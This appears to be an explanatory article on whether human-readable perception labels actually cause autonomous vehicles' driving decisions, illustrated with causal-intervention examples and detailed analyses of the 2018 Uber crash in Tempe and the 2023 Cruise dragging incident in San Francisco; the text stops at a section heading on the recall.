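# Whether human-readable perception labels drive the decisions of autonomous vehicles

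## What a perception label is, and what it means for one to drive the car

An autonomous vehicle is a car whose software steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no help from a person. Between reading the sensors and controlling the car, the software usually computes descriptions that people can read, such as "cyclist", "red light" or "approaching stopped vehicle". These descriptions are called perception labels, or intermediate concepts. They appear on screens in test cars and at remote support desks, and in the logs that investigators read after a crash.

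A label on a car's screen sometimes explains why the car acts as it does, depending on how the label connects to the rest of the software. This connection can differ between two cars with identical screens. When the screen shows "cyclist" and the car slows, a passenger will naturally conclude that the car slowed because the software recognised a cyclist, but this may be wrong.

### One cyclist, from sensor to brake

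Suppose a car travels along a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and a cyclist rides 30 metres ahead at 4 metres per second. The gap closes at 6 metres per second, which leaves five seconds to respond.

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical modular pipeline, in which separate programs each do one step and pass on the result. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Detection marks out a region of space as an object, such as something narrow 30 metres ahead. Classification then produces the label by giving the object a type, often as a set of probabilities, such as 0.90 for cyclist, 0.08 for pedestrian and 0.02 for unknown.

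Tracking then matches each object in the current frame to the same object in earlier frames, so the system can estimate its speed and direction. Modular systems typically detect first and track afterwards, according to *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, and the hard part is matching many moving objects in real time. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Cyclists, pedestrians and cars move differently, so a forecasting model that receives the wrong type can become much less certain about an object's future, and the car's own plan may then change abruptly. Autoware's *map based prediction*, a module in an open-source driving system, attaches a predicted path to each tracked object and has a separate minimum-speed setting for people on crosswalks.

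The planner comes last and chooses the path and speed of the ego vehicle, the car that the software is driving. It outputs a trajectory, a planned sequence of future positions, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and braking.

The label "cyclist" can affect the car's behavior in at least two places, the forecast and the planner. But the label comes with the object's position, speed and size, and a planner could sensibly slow down based on those alone.

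### Where the label sits

In a modular system, the label is an input to the driving decision. For example, Autoware's stop-planning module considers stopping for an object only if the object's type is configured for stopping and its sideways distance from the planned trajectory is under a set margin. Objects of type "unknown" have a separate margin. If the system misclassifies the cyclist as a type not configured for stopping, this module won't plan a stop for the cyclist, however close they are, though another module might.

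A stricter design computes the output from labels alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes image models with two stages. The first predicts labels, which the paper calls concepts, from the image, and the second computes the output from those concepts. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Because the second stage never receives the x-ray, anyone can edit a concept and see how the grade changes. A driving version would predict concepts such as "cyclist ahead" or "light is red" and choose a speed from those values alone. The number for "cyclist" may still carry other information about the scene, which researchers call leakage.

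End-to-end planners, which engineers train as a whole from sensor input to trajectory, often produce perception labels alongside the trajectory rather than using them to compute it. The network derives both the trajectory and a list of objects from the same internal values. Koh and colleagues write this arrangement as c ← x → y, where the input x feeds the concept c and the decision y separately, so editing c does not change y. Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), described the company's system similarly in a workshop talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. He said that engineers can prompt the network for objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, but that only the control actions matter in the car and everything else is auxiliary.

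Elluswamy added that auxiliary outputs can still help the network predict the correct controls. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auxiliary signals used only in training from interfaces that remain visible while the car drives. Training the network to recognise cyclists may therefore have shaped the planner, even if the "cyclist" label on the screen has no influence on how the car drives.

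The label may also be a sentence. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a trajectory, so the text "slowing for the cyclist" can accompany the slowing. Guan and colleagues list mismatch between explanation and action among the risks of these models. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), a paper on explanations from language models, observes that a prediction can depend on an explanation only if the model generates the explanation first. Text generated after the trajectory therefore cannot have influenced it. Some systems drop the text on the road. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, described attaching reasoning to the network during training and detaching it at run time, or keeping it only for debugging.

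Commercial systems mix these arrangements. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that communicate through learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers without human-readable names. The system also produces readable objects and attributes, which Waymo uses for safety validation. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory the planner generates. In such a design, the car could use a label to reject a trajectory even if it didn't use that label to propose one.

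### Five questions that sound like one

"The car recognised the cyclist" can be an answer to any of these:

1. Is the label correct? (Is there a cyclist?)
2. Does it appear on a screen or in a log?
3. Does the planner read it, in the sense that the value arrives as an input?
4. Does changing the label change the decision?
5. Does its learned meaning match its name?

A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of a Motional car with a cyclist, away from public roads. The perception system detected the cyclist, the dashboard included a map of its detections, and the car stopped reliably. Yet the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and was choosing trajectories that would have hit this one. A backup safety layer, a set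 of separate rules that can override the planner, stopped the car.

A planner can also receive a value without using it. Similarly, a neural network may not use a concept that researchers can recover from its internal values by training a small classifier, called a probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the internal values for the objects, but replacing those values no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments that removed the information a probe had found and then measured the model's behavior. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it. An engineer who finds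 "cyclist" inside an end-to-end planner therefore knows that the information is present, but not whether anything uses it.

A label's name may not match what it responds to. Suppose a "cyclist" label has learned to respond to anything narrow near the kerb. It may be correct on every street in the test set, and flipping it may change the car's plan every time, but the car will still brake for parking meters. Researchers use the term "reasoning shortcuts" for correct decisions that rest on such mislearned concepts.

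### Faithfulness and causal use

Faithfulness is the degree to which a label or explanation reflects what produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a display that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use the display make better judgements because sensible-looking highlights accompany good answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. A dashboard could help a safety driver in the same way, so a driver's improved performance doesn't prove that the labels are faithful.

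Jacovi and Goldberg also object to scoring faithfulness against correct answers, because an explanation should be faithful even when the system is wrong. If a car brakes for a vehicle that is not there, the label "stopped vehicle" is false but may still accurately reflect why the car braked. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree that varies with the task and the input. For example, a label might control the car's plan at junctions but have no effect on motorways.

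Causal use is a narrower property and an easier one to test. A label has causal use when the decision changes if someone changes the label alone and holds everything else fixed. Write T for the trajectory, L for the label, and z for everything in the scene and the software that does not itself depend on the label. Then the label has causal use in scene z if, for some two values a and b,

T(do(L = a), z) ≠ T(do(L = b), z).

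The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the value by hand and observes what the system then does. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, defines the operation as replacing the rule that normally computes the variable with a constant, then letting the rest of the model run. For the cyclist, do(L = "unknown") means replacing the classifier's answer with "unknown", whatever the cameras recorded. The intervention takes place inside the software, so the physical scene can stay the same.

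If the prediction module uses the label, z must be defined so that the forecast can change with the label. A tester who edits the label at the planner's input but keeps the old forecast will miss any effect the label has through the forecast, and may wrongly conclude that the label doesn't affect the car's decisions.

A real cyclist produces both the label "cyclist" and braking, so logs in which the two occur together don't establish that the label causes the braking. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) gives the general rule that, when a common cause affects both X and the outcome, the average outcome when one sets X to x can differ from the average among cases where X happened to equal x. On the road, the cyclist makes the classifier output "cyclist" and also puts a solid object at short range. A planner that responds only to the object will therefore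 brake when the label appears, even though it never receives the label.

### Two planners with the same record

In this invented example, planner A brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the label is "cyclist" and otherwise holds its speed. Planner B ignores the label and brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the nearest object is closer than 25 metres. The first six rows below come from a recorded drive. In the last two, a tester has changed only the label.

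| Frame | Label | Distance to nearest object | Braking, planner A | Braking, planner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyclist | 12 m | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 2 | cyclist | 18 m | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 3 | cyclist | 22 m | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 4 | car | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | car | 55 m | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | car | 70 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2, edited | car | 18 m | 0 | 3 m/s² |
| 4, edited | cyclist | 40 m | 3 m/s² | 0 |

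On the recorded drive, the label predicts braking perfectly for both planners, and more data of the same kind would not tell them apart. The edit to frame 2 does, because planner A's braking drops from 3 to 0 while planner B's stays at 3.

At 10 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² stops a car in about 16.7 metres, so if the cyclist in frame 2 has stopped, either planner stops the car with a little over a metre to spare. If the classifier wrongly outputs "car", planner A keeps driving and reaches the cyclist in 1.8 seconds. That error doesn't affect planner B, but planner B also doesn't benefit from an early, correct "cyclist" label at 40 metres.

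Editing the label in a single frame may not show whether a planner uses it. Suppose planner C brakes if the label is "cyclist" or if the nearest object is within 25 metres, and makes the same decisions as the other two planners on all six recorded frames. Editing the label in frame 2 changes nothing, because the object is close enough to trigger the brakes anyway, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that the label has no effect. But editing the label in frame 4 makes planner C brake. A null result therefore applies only to the scene tested, and a tester needs scenes where the label could plausibly change the decision.

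### Who relies on labels

Safety drivers, who sit in test cars ready to take over, use labels to judge how far to trust the car. In the Motional tests, the dashboard also showed a "Close to cyclist" reading from a modified planner, which stayed below 1 per cent. Kenny and colleagues report that the driver grew more cautious and began handing over control at lower speeds. This was wise, because the low reading suggested that the car was not stopping for the cyclist. A driver who relied only on the perception map would have seen that the cyclist was correctly detected and had no reason to slow down.

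Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes remote agents who view live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and who answer questions that the car sends. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the driving system can use or reject their advice, and reports about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If the system doesn't use an agent's correction, the agent may wrongly believe that a hazard has been dealt with.

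The opposite danger is that a wrong answer takes effect. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such case. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes this as a car relying on bad information. That is probably right, but the findings cover a single run, and other vehicles were also passing the bus. Replaying the scene with "Yes", and again with no answer, would show how much the reply contributed.

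If a label doesn't affect how the car drives, engineers can spend months improving the cyclist classifier without changing the car's driving. Investigators may also blame the wrong component. If the log shows "cyclist" two seconds before an impact, an investigator may conclude that the planner had the label and chose badly, when the label never reached the planner. An investigator can just as easily mistake a wrong label in the log for the cause of the crash, and the company then repairs the classifier but leaves the fault that produced the trajectory in the car.

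## The 2018 Tempe crash: changing labels erased the pedestrian's motion

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road has no crosswalk there. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second) in the right-hand lane, with one test operator in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, but never as a pedestrian.

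The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual document from the investigation, gives the software's rules and its log. Together they indicate that the labels affected the car's forecasts, but that most of the harm came from how often the labels changed. Many news stories instead treated the missing label as the cause.

### From label to predicted path

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown, and assigned it a goal based on that class. An object labeled "vehicle" in a travel lane, for example, generally got the goal of driving along that lane with the traffic. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its previously detected locations, to generate several possible trajectories. If a predicted path crossed the car's path, the software changed the car's plan or began an emergency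 response.

When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. If a person had walked three metres across the road before the change, the software kept their current position but ignored that movement. The forecast then depended on the goal assigned to the new class.

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

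The software could assign pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict their paths from their observed velocity, as long as it continuously detected them as pedestrians.

### The log

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, includes a corrected version of the log. In the table below, "left lane" means the through lane next to the car's own. The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar.

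| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | On the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | no |
| 5.2 | other | static | no |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static | no |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane | no |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | static after each change, otherwise along the left lane | no |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static | no |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | no |
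| 1.5 | other | static | partly |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane | fully |
| 0.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane | fully |

Radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history and no measurable velocity. It labeled her "other" for one second and predicted that she would stay still, though she kept walking. The label changed to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, and because of the change, the software again predicted that she would stay still.

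By 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had classified the pedestrian as a "vehicle" long enough to build a short tracking history. It combined that history with a vehicle's usual goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, which she had just entered. Over the next second or so the label alternated several times, and after each change the software again predicted that she would stay still. It made the same prediction when it relabeled her a "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, then a tenth of a second later predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

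At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane and labelled "other". The software planned to steer around her to the right. That would be reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, so the car would have steered towards the side she was heading for. At 1.2 seconds the label returned to "bicycle", which also wiped her motion history. The software assigned a bicycle in a lane the goal of riding along it, so it predicted that she would stay in front of the car, when she was in fact still crossing. The steering plan no longer worked, and the software correctly registered an emergency.

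At 3.9 seconds before impact, with the car still 243 feet (74 metres) away, a crude calculation from two of Herzberg's positions would have predicted her crossing almost exactly. The NTSB places her about 10 feet from the median kerb at 5.6 seconds before impact and roughly 20 feet from it, at the edge of the left lane, at 3.9 seconds. At that pace, about 6 feet per second, she would cross the 13.6-foot left lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The log shows her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

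### When the labels mattered

While a woman walked steadily across a road, the forecast in the log switched between "static" and "along the left lane" several times in about a second as the label switched. The stated rules explain how a change of label would change the forecast, and every row of the log matches them. Without those rules, the log would not prove that the labels caused the switching, since the lidar returns were changing too.

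The effect on the car's behaviour is harder to see. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the forecasts crossed the car's path, so the car had no reason to respond. Replacing a single "other" with "vehicle" 3 seconds before impact might have changed the forecast but probably not the driving. As with planner C, that null result would apply only to the moment tested. The whole sequence of label changes mattered, because each change discarded the evidence of motion from the previous few tenths of a second.

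In the last 2.5 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 44.6 mph to 39 mph for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. The label was "bicycle" for most of that time, so someone comparing the labels and speeds in the log could wrongly conclude that the car was slowing for a bicycle. The NTSB's final report states that the software did not reduce speed in response to the pedestrian.

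### Would the label "pedestrian" have saved her?

When the NTSB released its documents in November 2019, news stories focused on how Uber's software handled pedestrians outside crosswalks. Beene and Levin (2019) wrote in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. Two other articles went further, reporting that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk (McCausland, 2019, *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*; IEEE Spectrum, *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*).

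Uber's software could label people outside crosswalks as pedestrians. One sentence in the NTSB's automation report, read alone, seems to contradict this, because it says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian as she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But the same report describes how the software forecast the movement of pedestrians outside crosswalks, which required labelling them. The final report states that the system could identify pedestrians but had no goal of jaywalking to assign them. Templeton (2019), in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, retracted his earlier report on this point and suggested that the bicycle was probably why the software never labelled her correctly.

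Smart Cities Dive (2019) wrongly listed the software's labels for her as vehicle, pedestrian and "other". The software never labeled her a pedestrian, and the list omits "bicycle". Planetizen's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn’t Detect People Outside of Crosswalks* quotes the correct sequence, but that sequence contradicts the headline, since the car detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The NTSB's automation report is slightly inconsistent about her first label. Its text gives "other", the first label from lidar, while its table gives "vehicle", which came earlier from radar.

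An older story in Fortune (2018) came closer to the mechanism in one respect, relaying a report that Uber executives blamed software too inclined to dismiss objects in the car's path. The software did dismiss the pedestrian under its rule for "other" objects, but only while she was outside the car's path, and it did so because it had no forecast of her movement.

The following rough account of what different labels would have done is inferred from the stated rules, not from any test.

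If the software had consistently labelled the pedestrian "bicycle" from 5.2 seconds before impact, it would have assigned her the wrong goal but kept her history. By 3.9 seconds, that history would have held more than a second of steady sideways movement, and at least one of her possible trajectories might have crossed the car's lane. This label would probably have helped, but it might not have been enough. The NTSB does not say how much weight the software gave to history against the goal, and in the real log the predicted path followed the goal whenever there were only a few tenths of a second of history. A stable "other" label would have been much worse, because the software would have treated her as stationary throughout and counted her as an obstacle only when she reached the car's path, about 1.5 seconds before impact.

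If the label had alternated between "pedestrian" and "other" as quickly as the real one alternated between "vehicle" and "other", each return to "pedestrian" would have been a change of class, and the system would have discarded the pedestrian's motion history. It would also have assigned her no explicit goal, because there was no crosswalk nearby. It could predict her path from her velocity only while it continuously detected her as a pedestrian, and each of those periods would have been very short. The car would probably still have hit her, even though the log would have contained the correct label several times.

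If the software had labeled the woman a "pedestrian" from 5.2 seconds before impact and kept that label, it could have used her velocity. The final report says only that the software "might" then have predicted a midblock crossing. If it had, the car would have had plenty of time to react.

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to begin an ordinary stop no later than a little over two seconds before impact. A correct forecast before then would have let the planner stop the car without emergency braking.

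Under these rules, labelling Herzberg a pedestrian would not have been enough to save her, and it may not have been necessary. Templeton argues that losing the history of her motion was a greater error than misclassifying her. He writes that such systems make classification errors all the time, and that tracking an object without knowing what it is should make up for them. That seems right as a judgement on the design. He also holds that the missing jaywalking goal played no role, whereas the NTSB lists it among three reasons the system could not predict her path, alongside the failure to identify her and the loss of history. Templeton has the better case about what ran that night, because the software never applied its rules for pedestrians to her. But the missing goal still matters to what would have happened if the software had labelled her correctly, because without that goal the correct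 label would have needed to last.

### What the label did not cause

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the bad forecasts had left too little time for an ordinary stop. Separate rules determined what the car did next, and they would have applied in the same way if the label had been correct but late.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking beyond the limits above. When the software detected one, it began "action suppression", holding back any planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software braked if it could still prevent the collision within the limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard just to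 reduce the impact.

In Tempe the suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded as it ended. The final report states that the operator got no alert when the suppression began, although IEEE Spectrum says the software gave one then. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had started by then.

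Removing the one-second wait, which critics have focused on, would have changed little by itself. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so without the wait it would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The operator would have had one more second of warning. If Uber had also allowed braking to reduce the force of a crash, a rough calculation from the logged speeds puts the impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The speed would not have dropped further because the braking could build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash (20 m/s² each second), the same calculation gives an impact speed in the low 20s.

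The Volvo's factory safety systems could warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was in control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a closed course, where a standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed. No comparable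 backup layer was running in Tempe, whereas one stopped the Motional car when its planner would have hit the cyclist.

The last factor was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Templeton agrees with leaving the software out of the probable cause, arguing that every test vehicle has flaws that would lead to a crash if its safety driver were negligent. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for a test programme, but it doesn't explain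 why the car drove on, which it did mainly because of its forecasting rules.

### Uber's re-run

In response to an NTSB request for information, Uber simulated the crash using the recorded sensor data and a later version of its software, from September 2018. According to Uber, the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. Uber estimated that the software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

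The claim is plausible. At 4 seconds the car was almost 80 metres away, nearly twice the distance it needed to stop, even within the old braking limits. But this is Uber's own account of its software, on a crash that its engineers had spent months studying. And once the simulated car brakes, its sensor data would no longer match what the real car recorded, so the outcome depends on the simulator as well as the recording.

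The re-run is much weaker evidence about which fault mattered, because Uber had changed several things at once. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. Uber had also removed action suppression and relaxed the limit on how quickly braking could build up. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* adds that the company had improved its detection of pedestrians and bicycles, and the automation report mentions further changes without listing them.

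The result may not reflect the repair that seems most important, preserving an object's motion history when its label changes. If the new software labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and kept that label, it never had to preserve her history through a later change. Better classification and the new jaywalking goal could have produced the whole improvement. The emergency rules probably contributed nothing, since a car that starts braking gently at 4 seconds never reaches an emergency.

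Separating these effects would require rerunning the March 2018 software on the same recording and changing one thing each time. The label would stay at "bicycle" in the first run and "pedestrian" in the second. The third run would use the original changing labels but keep the pedestrian's motion history.

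## The 2023 Cruise crash: a correct pedestrian label and a wrong collision label

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, a modified Chevrolet Bolt belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise, was empty. It ran over her and stopped, then a fraction of a second later drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

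Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian, Cruise's software labelled this woman a pedestrian for more than half a minute before either car touched her. The Cruise car moved forward after the collision because its software labelled the collision a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and included a heavily redacted copy of the analysis in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the redactions hide even the number of cameras, and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends assuming that the published material shows Cruise in the best possible light. Exponent's account of the dragging is still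 fairly credible because nearly all of it counts against the car, but its claims about whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian call for more caution.

### The timeline

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light, with Cruise's car in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds before she fell into the Cruise car's lane.

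The table compares the output of each part of Cruise's software with what was happening at the time, counting from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Most of the entries come from Exponent. Those at 2.0 and 0.41 seconds before impact come from Koopman's reconstruction, and the wording of the wheel fault comes from Luu's published notes on the filing.

| Seconds from impact | Part of the software | Output | Actual situation |
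|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 to −2.9 | object tracking | pedestrian, tracked continuously | a pedestrian |
| −2.9 | prediction | nobody will enter the car's lane | the Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | object tracking | track dropped; "pedestrian" only intermittently, last at −0.3 | she is on the Nissan, then falls |
| −0.41 | collision checker | collision imminent | correct |
| −0.25 | obstacle detection | occupied space ahead | she is lying in front of the car |
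| 0 | collision detection | side impact | front impact |
| by 1.83 | lane position | not an acceptable place to stop | already in the outermost lane |
| 0 to 8.8 | object tracking | legs detected briefly, never classified or tracked | she is under the car |
| 5.8 | wheel-speed diagnostic | failed wheel-speed sensor | a wheel is caught on her leg |

The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again at 1.83 seconds. It reached 7.7 mph before its final stop at 8.8 seconds.

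### The label that chose the manoeuvre

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop away from traffic. The choice depended partly on the type of object the car had hit and where the impact was.

For this purpose the software recognised only two types of object. One was motor vehicles and other large objects. The other was vulnerable road users, and it took in everything else, including objects that the software could not classify. The location was front, rear, left or right. For anything other than a motor vehicle or large object, the rules that Exponent describes imply these responses:

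| Object label at impact | Location label | Response |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | front | emergency stop, stay put |
| unclassified | front | emergency stop, stay put |
| pedestrian | side | pull over to the outermost lane |
| unclassified | side | pull over to the outermost lane |

The car would have made the same manoeuvre if it had used the label "pedestrian" instead of "unclassified", but it would have stayed still if it had labelled the collision "front" instead of "side". Exponent therefore identifies the side-impact classification as the root cause of the dragging and finds that the intermittent pedestrian classification did not contribute to it. The 'pedestrian' finding applies only to the choice between "unclassified" and "pedestrian". The label "motor vehicle" might well have led to a different response, but the rules for it are redacted.

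The result also covers only the manoeuvre after the impact. Losing the pedestrian label may have mattered a second earlier, when the car needed to brake. Exponent reports that intermittent classification and tracking left the software with an unknown object it could not follow accurately, but doesn't estimate how much sooner the car would have braked with an unbroken track.

The collision detector got the location of the impact wrong because the lidar-based tracking had placed the woman beside the car. To decide which side of the car had been hit, the detector used the positions of tracked objects just before the impact. By then, the car's own body hid all of her from the lidar sensors except one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.

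A quarter of a second before the impact, the car began to brake and steer because another part of its software had detected occupied space directly ahead. This unnamed obstacle would have shown that the collision was frontal, but the car recorded a side collision, apparently because its collision detector consulted only the object tracks.

Even with the wrong collision label, the car might have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in the stored map, so the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place. Exponent calls the map error a contributing factor and the side-impact label the root cause. The difference seems to be one of emphasis, since correcting either error would probably have prevented the dragging.

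### Her legs were in view of a camera

The wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but never classified or tracked them.

Nothing in Exponent's published text suggests that this detection could have affected the choice of manoeuvre. The collision detector used tracks from before the impact, and the software never created a track for the legs afterwards. Finding the legs in the camera footage, or even in a list of raw detections, would not show that the part of the software choosing the manoeuvre had received that detection.

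Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona also connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. One operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", according to notes of an internal interview, but the car was already moving by then.

The car stopped because of a wrong diagnosis. At 3.8 seconds its traction control reacted to the woman's body resisting the motion. By 5.8 seconds the left rear wheel's rotation differed enough from the other wheels' that the software entered a degraded state, a mode for driving with a suspected malfunction. According to Luu's notes, the software had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. No sensor had failed, but the false label ended a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop. Koopman objects that this mode slows the car gradually,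 which fits the three seconds the car took to stop.

### Two true statements about classification

The system classified the pedestrian correctly before the Nissan hit her, but misclassified the crash when the Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later. Only the collision label determined the car's manoeuvre.

The rule for a frontal collision with a pedestrian was sensible, and the car would have stayed still if the software had applied it. But someone who read only the first statement would naturally conclude that the car detected a person and its planner responded badly. They might then look for a fault in the driving rules rather than in the perception software. The second statement can also mislead if "misclassified" is taken to mean that the software labeled the woman as an object. An engineer who believed that would improve the pedestrian classifier, which would not stop the next car in the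 same situation from pulling over.

The car moved because it had classified the crash as a side impact, so that label was faithful to the decision even though it was wrong. The earlier "pedestrian" label was correct but did not affect that decision.

Cruise made both statements when it published the findings in January 2024, and limited the first to the time before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It left out that the classification and tracking became intermittent between the two impacts, so a reader could easily assume that the Cruise car was still tracking her when it hit her.

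### What regulators could infer

On the morning after the crash, the US road safety regulator NHTSA asked Cruise whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. In the meeting that followed, Cruise's director of systems integrity said that both remote assistance and the sensors could detect the trapped pedestrian, according to notes quoted by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its dealings with regulators.

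The second answer was true of the left-hand camera, but not of the software that decided what the car did. Cruise's staff also did not mention that the car had moved after the impact, and connection problems interrupted the video that would have shown the movement. A regulator could reasonably have inferred from those answers that the car had detected the woman and stayed still because of it. The full video, which NHTSA received that afternoon, showed that the car had moved, but no video could show which label had caused the movement.

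Cruise initially explained the pullover in other ways. In notes preparing for the NHTSA meeting, it attributed the pullover to remote assistance having rated the collision as minor. That cannot be the cause, because the car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for remote assistance. On 16 October, Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the collision had triggered a pullover, and its notes of that answer do not mention a side-impact label. After the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, Cruise's chief legal officer summarised the department's main concern as the car's failure to distinguish a person from another object underneath it. If the DMV thought this failure explained the pullover, it was focusing on the wrong label, because the software would have treated an unidentified object exactly as it treated a person.

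### The recall

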